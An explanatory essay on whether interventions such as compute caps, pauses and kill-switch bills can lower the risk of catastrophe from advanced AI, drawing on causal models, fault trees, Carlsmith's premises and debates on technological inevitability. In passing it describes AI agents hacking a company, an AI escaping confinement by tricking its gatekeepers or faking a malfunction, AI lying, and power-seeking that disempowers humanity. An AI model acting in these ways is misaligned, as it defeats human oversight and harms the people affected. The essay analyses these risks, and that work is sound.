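# Whether interventions on advanced AI development can succeed: causal models and their evidence

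## What it means for an intervention to succeed

An intervention on advanced AI development is a deliberate attempt to make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems develop differently than they otherwise would. Governments, companies and campaigners attempt this through laws, pauses, limits on chips, agreements between states and safety research. Calls for interventions grew louder in 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from the developer OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer, and that in September the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed a slower pace, which President Trump dismissed. Whether interventions can make AI less dangerous is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous, and the answer depends first on what counts as success.

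A national rule could limit the share of compute that frontier developers use for capability research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tentatively proposes one version in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests shifting compute and staff away from automated AI research only after that research crosses a risk threshold.

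A frontier developer is a company or state project, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides compute among three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods, safety research makes models less likely to cause harm, and serving customers, which engineers call inference, includes answering questions, writing code and other paid work. All three need the same chips. The paper's reference developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Real splits seem similar in scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, finds that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between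 research and customers. It also estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference that year. Capping capability research at 5% of compute would cut the reference developer's share for it to a tenth of its former level.

Catastrophe has a narrow meaning in models of this kind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The AI Futures Project uses irreversible AI takeover, but acknowledges that the moment of takeover is hard to identify. One could place it at the point when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or as late as a billion deaths. A draft US bill of June 2026 sets a far lower threshold. It counts a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage,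 when an AI model contributes in certain ways, such as by a cyberattack, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Because these definitions differ, a probability estimated for one cannot be applied to another.

### Three senses of success

Supporters of the compute cap could claim success when the rule comes into force, when developers do less capability research than they otherwise would have, or when a catastrophe becomes less likely. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, makes a similar distinction by separating historical work on whether people managed to start governing a technology from work on whether their measures had any effect.

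In the United States, even adoption is some way off. The accord that six chief executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and in December Congress had not set guardrails of its own, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Two pending bills would give officials emergency powers rather than set a standing cap. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when facing an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after certain incidents. That bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

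A measure can also come into force and change very little. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the computing power it had then secured to Superalignment, a new team formed to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. About half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never came near that share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Much of this evidence is anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. One source also said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year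 for four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A compute cap would have the same defect if there were no agreed method of counting.

A case in which development changes but the risk does not is harder to find, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. The AI Futures Project instead argues that its own proposal, a cap at a constant share, gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak. Going too fast is more dangerous later, and extra time is also more valuable then, because stronger systems could help with safety research. Developers might therefore comply fully with the cap and slow down considerably, but with most of the delay coming when it matters least.

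There is some evidence of a similar gap in a more ordinary setting. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) examines the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It scores separately whether work under the framework improved governance (visibility, responsibility, and the capacity to correct mistakes) and whether it plausibly reduced risk. Governance was easier to improve than risk was to reduce. Risk reduction received full credit only where local work under the framework connected with people who had authority, and not always then. This setting is very different from losing control of frontier AI, so the finding applies to the compute cap only by analogy.

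A high remaining risk, however, does not prove that a measure failed, because success in lowering a risk is the difference between the risk with the measure and the risk without it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, all 24 AI risks kept at least a 5% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic efforts against them. These figures are judgements, and they cover harms beyond loss of control, including inequality and environmental damage. Each is an estimate of the risk with such efforts in place, so on its own it cannot show how much the efforts lowered the risk.

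### What would have happened otherwise

Any claim about what the risk would have been without an intervention depends on a causal model, because nobody can observe that counterfactual. The most common mistake is to infer causation from correlation.

If developers that pause their work tend to have safer models, the reason may be that pausing makes models safer, or that cautious managers both pause more often and build more carefully. In the second case, the pause itself might add nothing. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with this second structure, in which a woman's potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The same numbers can be used here, with caution in place of the deficiency, pausing in place of eating bananas, and a safe model in place of a migraine. One developer in five is cautious. A cautious developer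 pauses with probability 0.9 and has a safe model with probability 0.9; for the others, both probabilities are 0.1. Most developers that pause are therefore cautious, and about 65% of those that pause have safe models, against 12% of those that do not. If a government forced every developer to pause, still only one in five would be cautious, and the share with safe models would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, the same as if the government forbade pauses.

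The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives the two quantities different notation. Pr(safe | pause) is the probability that a model is safe given that an observer sees its developer pause. Pr(safe | do(pause)) is the probability that it is safe given that someone makes the developer pause, whatever its own inclinations. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, "do" removes the arrows that point into the pause, so pausing no longer indicates how cautious the developer is. A legislator needs the second probability. Without an experiment, an analyst can sometimes recover it by comparing developers that are equally cautious. In the example, 90% of cautious developers have safe models whether they pause or not. This comparison requires measuring caution, which outsiders may not be able to do.

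The bias can run in the opposite direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training. If alarming incidents prompt pauses, pauses will cluster around dangerous systems and look useless or even harmful where they help.

An intervention's average effect doesn't show whether it made the difference in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who inhales asbestos and develops lung cancer. Of people like him, 11% develop lung cancer if exposed to asbestos and 6% if not. Some would develop it either way, and some would not develop it in either case. Others would develop it only if exposed, and asbestos might even protect a few. The two percentages don't determine how many people are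 in each group. Possible histories of AI under a cap can be grouped in the same way. If a country adopts the cap and no catastrophe follows, the cap may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent.

A law is also weaker than Pearl's "do", which overrides a variable's usual causes. Causal theorists call an intervention soft when it changes a variable but leaves those causes in place. For example, cash payments to parolees raise their income, but jobs, savings and family still affect it. A compute cap is soft because it slows capability research while commercial pressure and rivalry continue to drive it.

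### The chain from rule to outcome

Several links connect a proposed cap to a lower probability of catastrophe. Each link is a step in a causal chain and holds with some probability given that the earlier steps held. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risks, warns in its causal diagrams that analysts who overlook a path that bypasses a step can misjudge the risk and where to intervene.

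First, the course of AI must be open to change, and the change must last. The cap achieves little if developers would reach the same systems at about the same date anyway, or if they make up the lost ground soon after a later government lifts it. Next, the cap must be adopted, meaning that it enters into force. Developers must then comply, which is hard to check because much research serves both safety and capability, and a developer could report capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes placing auditors inside the companies and requiring developers to publish most of the code and results from their safety compute, so that any developer that used it for capability research would share the gains with competitors.

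A cap can fail to have its intended effect even if developers obey it. Substitution occurs when a developer makes up for the restricted input with another, such as by using better algorithms to compensate for having fewer chips. Displacement occurs when rivals carry on the work that a restrained developer gives up, as Chinese companies could under an American cap. Any slowdown that remains must lower the risk, and whether it does depends on where the danger lies and how much protection safety research can provide in the extra time. This benefit must also outweigh any harm from backfire, which can occur if, for instance, unused chips and ideas accumulate during the cap and allow a sudden advance when it ends.

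How to fix a failed intervention depends on which link in its causal chain failed. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, sorts governance failures by that link. In one of its examples, a regulator receives mandatory reports on AI systems but has no power to pause them, so more detailed reports would not help.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The following figures are inventions, chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose that the course of AI is certainly open to lasting change. A legislature adopts the cap with probability 0.3, and if it does, developers comply with probability 0.6. Substitution and displacement cancel half of the slowdown. A full slowdown would cut the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and adoption by itself causes harm worth 1 point. The net gain is

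0.3 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 20 − 1) = 1.5 percentage points.

Once in force, the cap lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points on average, but it also causes harm that raises the probability by 1 point, so the net reduction is 5 points. The legislature has only a 30% chance of adopting the cap, which brings the expected reduction down to 1.5 points. Most of the cap's potential 20-point reduction is lost along the causal chain, although no single step looks hopeless. If adoption caused 7 points of harm instead of 1, the cap would raise the probability of catastrophe by an expected 0.3 points.

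| Assumptions | Sum | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 1 point | 0.3 × (6 − 1) | 1.5 |
| Harm of 7 points | 0.3 × (6 − 7) | −0.3 |
| Harm of 7 points, adoption 0.6 | 0.6 × (6 − 7) | −0.6 |
| Harm of 7 points, compliance 0.9 | 0.3 × (9 − 7) | 0.6 |
| Harm of 7 points, but only if developers comply | 0.3 × 0.6 × (10 − 7) | 0.54 |
| Harm of 1 point, half the slowdown brings a quarter of the benefit | 0.3 × (0.6 × 5 − 1) | 0.6 |

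The probability of adoption multiplies everything else, so it affects the size of the expected result but not its sign. If campaigners double the chance that a harmful cap is adopted, they double the expected harm. Better compliance can turn a loss into a gain, because it raises the benefit and, on these assumptions, does not change the harm.

The result depends heavily on two of those assumptions. The first is that effects are proportional to the slowdown, so half the delay brings half the protection. If the AI Futures Project is right that a constant cap gains its time mostly at low levels of capability, the remaining half of the delay could protect much less, as in the last row. The second is that adopting the cap causes the harm even if developers ignore it. That might be true of a cap that drives research into secrecy as soon as it passes, but not of harm from a stock of unused chips,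 which builds up only if developers obey. With 7 points of that kind of harm, the cap comes out ahead again.

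## Diagrams, fault trees and probability chains built so far

Researchers have been drawing explicit models of the path to an AI catastrophe for at least a decade. Most start from the catastrophe and work back to the events that would have to come first. The models treat an intervention as something that makes one of those events less likely. They usually leave out whether a legislature adopts a rule or developers obey it.

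### A fault tree for superintelligence

Safety engineers use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. They put the accident at the top and the events that could combine to cause it below. An AND gate means all the events beneath it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, draw such a tree, called ASI-PATH, for an AI that seizes control from humanity. In their model, a first "seed" AI becomes superintelligent, meaning significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, by repeatedly improving its own hardware or software.

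The catastrophe requires six conditions at once: superintelligence is possible by this route, people build a seed AI, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. Because AND gates join these conditions, an intervention that reliably blocked any one of them would prevent the catastrophe.

Lower down, many of the gates are OR gates, which are harder to block because stopping one kind of project leaves the others open. For example, the seed could be any of several kinds of newly designed AI, a digital copy of a human brain, or something nobody has thought of yet.

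To add interventions, Barrett and Baum use a second convention, the influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from a decision to each event whose probability it changes. They include five interventions and give reasons why each could fail.

| Intervention | Events it acts on | Why it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards that stop or redirect risky projects | Creation of each kind of seed AI; development without containment | Boards misjudge the risk, lack authority abroad or never learn of secret projects |
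| Encouraging safety research | Every way in which attempts at safe goals can go wrong | Informal encouragement carries little institutional weight, and it may be unclear which work lowers the risk |
| Enhancing human abilities so that people keep up with AI | Slow self-improvement | Self-improvement is fast, the technology comes too late, or enhanced people build unsafe AI |
| Confinement built into the AI system | Escape of a superintelligence | The AI tricks its gatekeepers, fakes a malfunction or uses a channel its designers missed |
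| Enforcement by the first AI systems against others | Escape of a superintelligence | The first systems lack the motive or the ability to stop the others |

Each event has its own arrow because an intervention may work well against one event and badly against another. Review boards might work better against AI modelled partly on the brain, which could need large dedicated projects, than against AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet. Safety research has 30 arrows because each of three approaches to safe goals can fail in five ways, either before or during self-improvement. A single figure for the effect of safety research would average over all 30.

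The tree also shows how delaying a seed AI could both help and harm. Its designers would have more time to make it safe, but better hardware and software might let it improve itself faster, and people could find it harder to contain. ASI-PATH cannot show which effect is larger, because Barrett and Baum treat each event as either happening or not and assign no probabilities.

In some places they are also unsure which gate to draw, and they mark these gates "AND/OR?". For example, four kinds of safety measure could go into the AI before its launch, and perhaps one would be enough, or perhaps all four are necessary. Suppose each measure works with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If one is enough, safety before launch fails only when all four do, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If all four are necessary, it fails about 94% of the time. Knowing which gate is right would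 matter much more than having better estimates for the individual measures.

Convergence Analysis draws a more general diagram, which also covers pandemics and other disasters. An intervention in it can make a step less likely, or change how the step happens so that the next one is less likely to follow. If a catastrophe requires every step, halving the probability of any one step halves the risk, provided that the other probabilities stay the same. This suggests that funders should look for the step whose probability is cheapest to halve. Convergence Analysis cites an argument that funders should spread resources over several steps, because the first improvements at each step cost less than later ones, so the cheapest step changes as they spend. It did not design its diagrams to produce cost-effectiveness figures, though, and they leave out feedback, such as a smaller disaster that makes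 people more cautious.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, attaches probabilities to a chain of this kind. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His chain concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of what they could gain from power over people. By 2070:

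1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
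6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the estimates. The result was about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate highly unstable and asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

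He does not assess interventions, but an analyst can place them in his chain. Liability for harm could weaken the incentives in premise 2. Safety research could make premise 3 less likely, and emergency powers to shut systems down could do the same for premise 5. Halving the probability of any one premise, with the rest unchanged, would cut a 10% risk to 5%.

It is harder to say which premise a compute cap would affect. If it delayed such systems by two years, they would be almost as likely to exist by 2070 as before, so premise 1 would hardly change. The benefit would have to come through later premises, for instance if safety researchers had more time or governments could respond to early incidents. Such incidents, which Carlsmith calls warning shots, include weaker AI systems lying to people, breaking out of contained environments or gaining unauthorised access to resources. The Hugging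 Face breach of 2026 resembles what he describes. He argues that fast progress leaves less time to learn from such warnings, but he doubts that warnings are enough. A developer that penalises an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect, and some developers may carry on for profit despite knowing the danger.

Premise 5 already includes a forecast of policy. When Carlsmith considers whether people could correct a failure, he expects serious incidents to lead to product recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements. If he expects a certain law, its effect is already part of his 10%, and subtracting it from that figure would count it twice. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a related error, sleepwalk bias, in which forecasters underestimate how much people will do to avert a predicted disaster. Their estimates of the risk without the intervention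 will be too high, and they may then give the intervention too much credit.

Carlsmith also treats his total as a lower bound for this type of catastrophe, because it could occur even if some premises were false. For example, people could build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Reducing the probability of premise 2 to zero would make the product zero, but some risk would remain.

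### From a map of the debate to working software

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project has a wider scope than Carlsmith's argument. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) introduces it as a map of the disputed hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk and how they relate. According to the project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the map builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It starts with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, then covers possible routes to highly capable machines, disputes about how suddenly those machines would improve, and ways people could lose control of them.

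The map shows interventions mainly as programmes of safety research, linked to the hypotheses on which their success depends. It also links the hypotheses to one another. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent with goals affects whether it is likely to modify itself, which affects how fast it could improve, and further links lead towards catastrophe. Someone who rejects the hypothesis that AI will act as an agent can see which later estimates should change.

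An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one item changes the estimate for another, not necessarily that the first causes the second. A policy that changes one item may therefore have no effect on the items its arrows lead to.

The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and calculate the chances of particular catastrophes, and the summary report describes a first software version that can take such numbers. Martin, Chrisman and Englander later published a working model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), but it quantifies much less than the full map. It contains Carlsmith's six premises and a few general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. Users enter their own probabilities and choose how much weight to give each part. The model has no separate input for safety research or regulation, so anyone who wants to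 test a policy must first estimate how far it would change one of the premises and enter the new figure. Making that estimate is harder than the multiplication the software does.

*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks, diagrams where each item has a table of its probabilities, given the items that lead into it. The system first arranges an argument's claims into a hierarchy and then adds the probabilities. Meyer reports that it extracted Carlsmith's argument and reduces weeks of manual work to minutes.

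To evaluate a policy with a network like this, an analyst would change the table for one item and recalculate everything that depends on it. Meyer presents policy evaluation as one purpose of the system, but he claims only that extraction is feasible. He calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary. Even a perfect extraction would only reproduce what an author believed, including any confusion of correlation with cause.

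### Whether multiplying steps misleads

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. A little over 50% at each stage is enough to produce that figure. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses the forecast as its example of an error that affects long chains of probabilities.

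Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's reasons. Forecasters often fail to imagine what they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well. If Trump won the early contests, he would be a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and so more likely to pass the later stages. People also prefer middling probabilities, so a list with enough stages can make anything look unlikely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* shows how confident accurate estimates may have to be. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. That corresponds to roughly 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for getting through the convention once he had them, which many people would have thought overconfident.

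Yudkowsky recommends avoiding this style of reasoning altogether. His worst example was Kaufman's calculation of whether frozen bodies could be revived. Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method but defends it.

The same objection applies to arguments against interventions. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can divide the path to catastrophe into many steps, and someone who doubts regulation can do the same with the path from a bill to a safer world. Ten steps at 80% each give an 11% chance that all of them happen, while ten at 95% give 60%. It is very hard to tell from intuition whether a step deserves 80% or 95%.

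Correlation between links matters as much. Suppose a cap works only if a government adopts it and developers comply, and each has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives 25%. But both may depend on whether officials take the danger seriously. Suppose there is an even chance that they do, and that each link then holds independently with probability 0.9, but otherwise with probability 0.1. Each link still has an average probability of 0.5, but the probability that both hold is now 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%. The first calculation was wrong because it used the average probability of compliance instead of the probability of compliance given adoption. Most governments that adopt the cap take the danger seriously, so the probability given adoption is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives 41%.

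With separate routes, by contrast, relying on the same officials lowers the chance of success. Suppose a cap and a public programme of safety research would each be enough alone, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 75% if they are independent, but 59% if both depend on the same officials, as above.

| | Independent | Dependent on the same officials |
|---|---|---|
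| Both links must hold | 25% | 41% |
| Either route is enough | 75% | 59% |

A common cause makes a chain more likely to hold but a set of alternatives less reliable. Campaigners who pursue several policies have less protection against failure than it seems if the policies all need the same political support. *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants* warns more generally that forecasters who oversimplify how their propositions relate can make substantial errors and spend their effort on the wrong uncertainties.

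This problem may appear in MTAIR's software. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy asked several researchers for their own estimates of Carlsmith's premises. When Martin and colleagues multiplied each reviewer's figures, the median result was 9.15%. They also fitted a curve to the answers for each premise and combined the curves, and half of the resulting distribution lay below 1%. This second method treats the six inputs as independent, which they acknowledge is probably wrong. If reviewers who give one premise a high probability tend to do the same for the others, this assumption would explain part of the gap between the two results, because it mixes one person's high estimates with another's low ones.

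Allowing for uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's probabilities lowers the median estimate of AI risk but hardly changes the mean. An author writing as Froolow argued that the risk looks smaller once analysts allow for this uncertainty. Martin and colleagues reproduced the effect, with the median falling from 5% to about 0.75% as they increased the uncertainty. The mean stayed nearly the same because, when the inputs are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means. A few very high values balance the many low ones. Decisions based on expected harm depend on the mean, so the extra uncertainty gives little reason to treat the risk as smaller.

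If survival requires six successes, the illusion reverses, and more uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely. Researchers disagree about which description fits. Nate Soares, who expects alignment to be extremely difficult, argues that many things must all go right, because any one of a large number of developers could cause a catastrophe. The opposing view, which Martin and colleagues associate with Holden Karnofsky, is that people have survived earlier dangers without a complete plan, so a policy can be useful even if it isn't part of a perfect set.

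Listing alternative routes to an outcome can also inflate its estimated probability, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is about 18%. Someone who finds 2% hard to distinguish from 10% could assign 10% to each route and arrive at about 65%.

Carlsmith accepts much of the criticism of long chains. He tried to reduce the bias by restating his argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well. But he replies that a forecaster who gives a single overall probability may be assuming the same steps without stating them. If a catastrophe requires several things to happen, leaving them unstated does not make it more likely. Similarly, someone who feels that a pause would work has also assumed that governments would adopt it and developers would obey.

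### Finding the disagreement

An explicit chain at least shows where people disagree. In Martin and colleagues' model, the reviewers nearly agree on Carlsmith's last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. They disagree most plainly about the first, with answers on whether the AI systems he describes would be feasible in time spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. These answers predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now, but they show which premises were worth arguing about.

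This works only if people accept the same steps, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's. At a later workshop on the model, several participants wanted to split premise 3 into the chance that someone builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. The distinction matters for policy because a careful developer's safe AI might help defend against a reckless competitor's. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, treating an AI's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as a separate precondition.

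Martin and colleagues have seen models settle disputes in other fields. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had argued for decades over how to decommission oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on one plan, which California made law. This account comes from the modellers themselves, and the options were known and few. A recent exercise on AI risk brought experts together with superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The two groups agreed on many forecasts about future AI but still disagreed about the danger after discussing it. Part of the difference seemed to come from a general distrust of long, abstract arguments, which can't be reduced to disagreement over a single premise.

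Finding the disputed premise doesn't establish its probability either. Two experts on AI risk may give 15% and 80% for the same event, a gap that Martin and colleagues consider abnormal in other fields, and there are no past cases to check either estimate against. For a compute cap, the probabilities that matter include the chance that developers would obey it and the chance that their rivals would overtake them. Carlsmith's premises and MTAIR's software don't include either probability separately, so the figures have to come from evidence about governments, companies and chips.

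## Whether the course of AI can be changed, and whether the change lasts

The invented example of a compute cap assumed that the course of AI can be changed and that the change can last. Some people who build AI think the same systems will arrive whatever anyone does, and that an intervention can at most affect who builds them.

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome could have been different if people had chosen differently. Persistence is how long an intervention's effect lasts before later events cancel it. The common remark that "someone else would have built it" involves both. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. If someone had persuaded Bell to abandon his invention, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Closing a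 single AI company could similarly affect what AI can do only until a competitor reaches the same point.

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually, interventions could still change when it arrives, which other technologies arrive before it, or what form it takes. A compute cap mainly aims to delay its arrival. Public funding for safety research aims to produce methods of controlling powerful AI before that AI exists. A subsidy for AI tools that help workers, rather than replace them, would aim to change the form AI takes.

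### The argument that the future is fixed

The best-known recent argument that the course of AI can't be changed comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, claim that "humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers may slow but that still reaches the valley floor.

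Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous discovery. Every invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, several people tend to find the next step independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium without knowing of each other's work. Hans von Ohain reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

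This is good evidence that removing one inventor changes little, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of a law that binds every inventor or a shortage of something they all need. Hall and Héroult both relied on electricity, so if generators had come ten years later, both men would probably have succeeded later too. If new models appear soon after the compute for them does, as the GPT-4 example suggests, then anything that delays the compute also delays the models.

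Barnett and colleagues also cite societies that developed apart. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years, but both had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, money, tax officials and standing armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which every society eventually finds.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answers with examples of technologies that societies missed or lost. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used wheels for transport, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Greeks of the second century BC had a geared device for calculating the movements of the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The recipe for Roman concrete disappeared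 for nearly two thousand years.

These examples are more compatible than they seem. The similarities suggest that many technologies are eventually invented, and the gaps show that the date can shift by a thousand years or more. But gaps that long depended on isolation. Today's frontier developers buy similar chips and hire from one another, so an idea that one of them misses is unlikely to stay missing for many years.

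The economic part of the argument is that AI could in principle do any task, so Barnett and colleagues expect it to raise productivity almost everywhere, and a country that declines it to fall far behind. They also expect AI that merely assists people to lose out to AI that works without them. A vacuum cleaner needs someone to push it, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. If they are right, economic incentives affect the form AI takes as well as whether it arrives, and a rule favouring assistive tools would work against those incentives for as long as it lasted.

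Finally, they list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to limit them.

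The list is selective. China, for example, kept the technique of making silk from spreading westward for several centuries, although foreigners who learned it stood to make a great deal of money. The listed controls also failed only in the sense that they did not stop a technology permanently. Barnett and colleagues do not estimate how much Britain's ban delayed industrialisation in other countries, or how far the American rules held back encryption. A control on AI that collapsed after five years would fail as a permanent ban, but it might still satisfy campaigners who wanted an extra year or two for safety research.

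Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating a powerful technology may be possible, but they think humanity cannot give one up entirely. Their essay ends by inviting engineers to join Mechanize and help speed up the inevitable, which makes sense only if the date can change. Drago considers this hypocritical, and compares it to Marx calling for a revolution that he believed history guaranteed. But someone can consistently think an event is certain and want it sooner. The problem for Mechanize is instead that if its founders can bring full automation forward, other people may be able to delay it.

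### What stays open

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) presents an older, more cautious version of the same idea, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. On this view, if researchers neglect a capability, people will still reach it by another route, or general progress will eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

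Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere. A permanent and effective ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second.

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't specify when capabilities will be obtained. He accepts that funding choices can bring some capabilities sooner, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which capabilities arrive, on laws and culture, and on chance. He adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Someone can therefore fully accept the conjecture and still support a pause of one year or even fifty years.

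Allan Dafoe's account suggests that people have less control over timing. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in February 2025. He said that historians who study single inventions closely tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose, and he thinks both can be right.

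In his account, military and economic competition connects them. A new technology does not itself force anyone to use it, but if one group gains an advantage by adopting it, the others must in time adopt it too or lose resources to that group. A community can choose differently only while competition is weak enough to allow it. *Technological Change and the International System* offers some statistical support for this. It examines two centuries of technology adoption and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated among states. The finding concerns the use of existing technologies more than the invention of new ones, but it suggests that restraint is hardest to sustain when several states are close in strength.

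The pressure is not constant, however. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments. If rivals could agree to hold back together, they would remove some of the pressure, so Mechanize's argument also depends on humanity continuing to coordinate as poorly as it usually has.

Dafoe describes a window of time for breakthroughs in AI, which depends on the price of compute. Researchers had some of the main ideas behind neural networks long before compute was cheap enough to make the networks useful. Once any doctoral student can afford enough compute to experiment, someone is very likely to find whatever the field has missed. A breakthrough can't come much before the window opens, and is unlikely to come long after.

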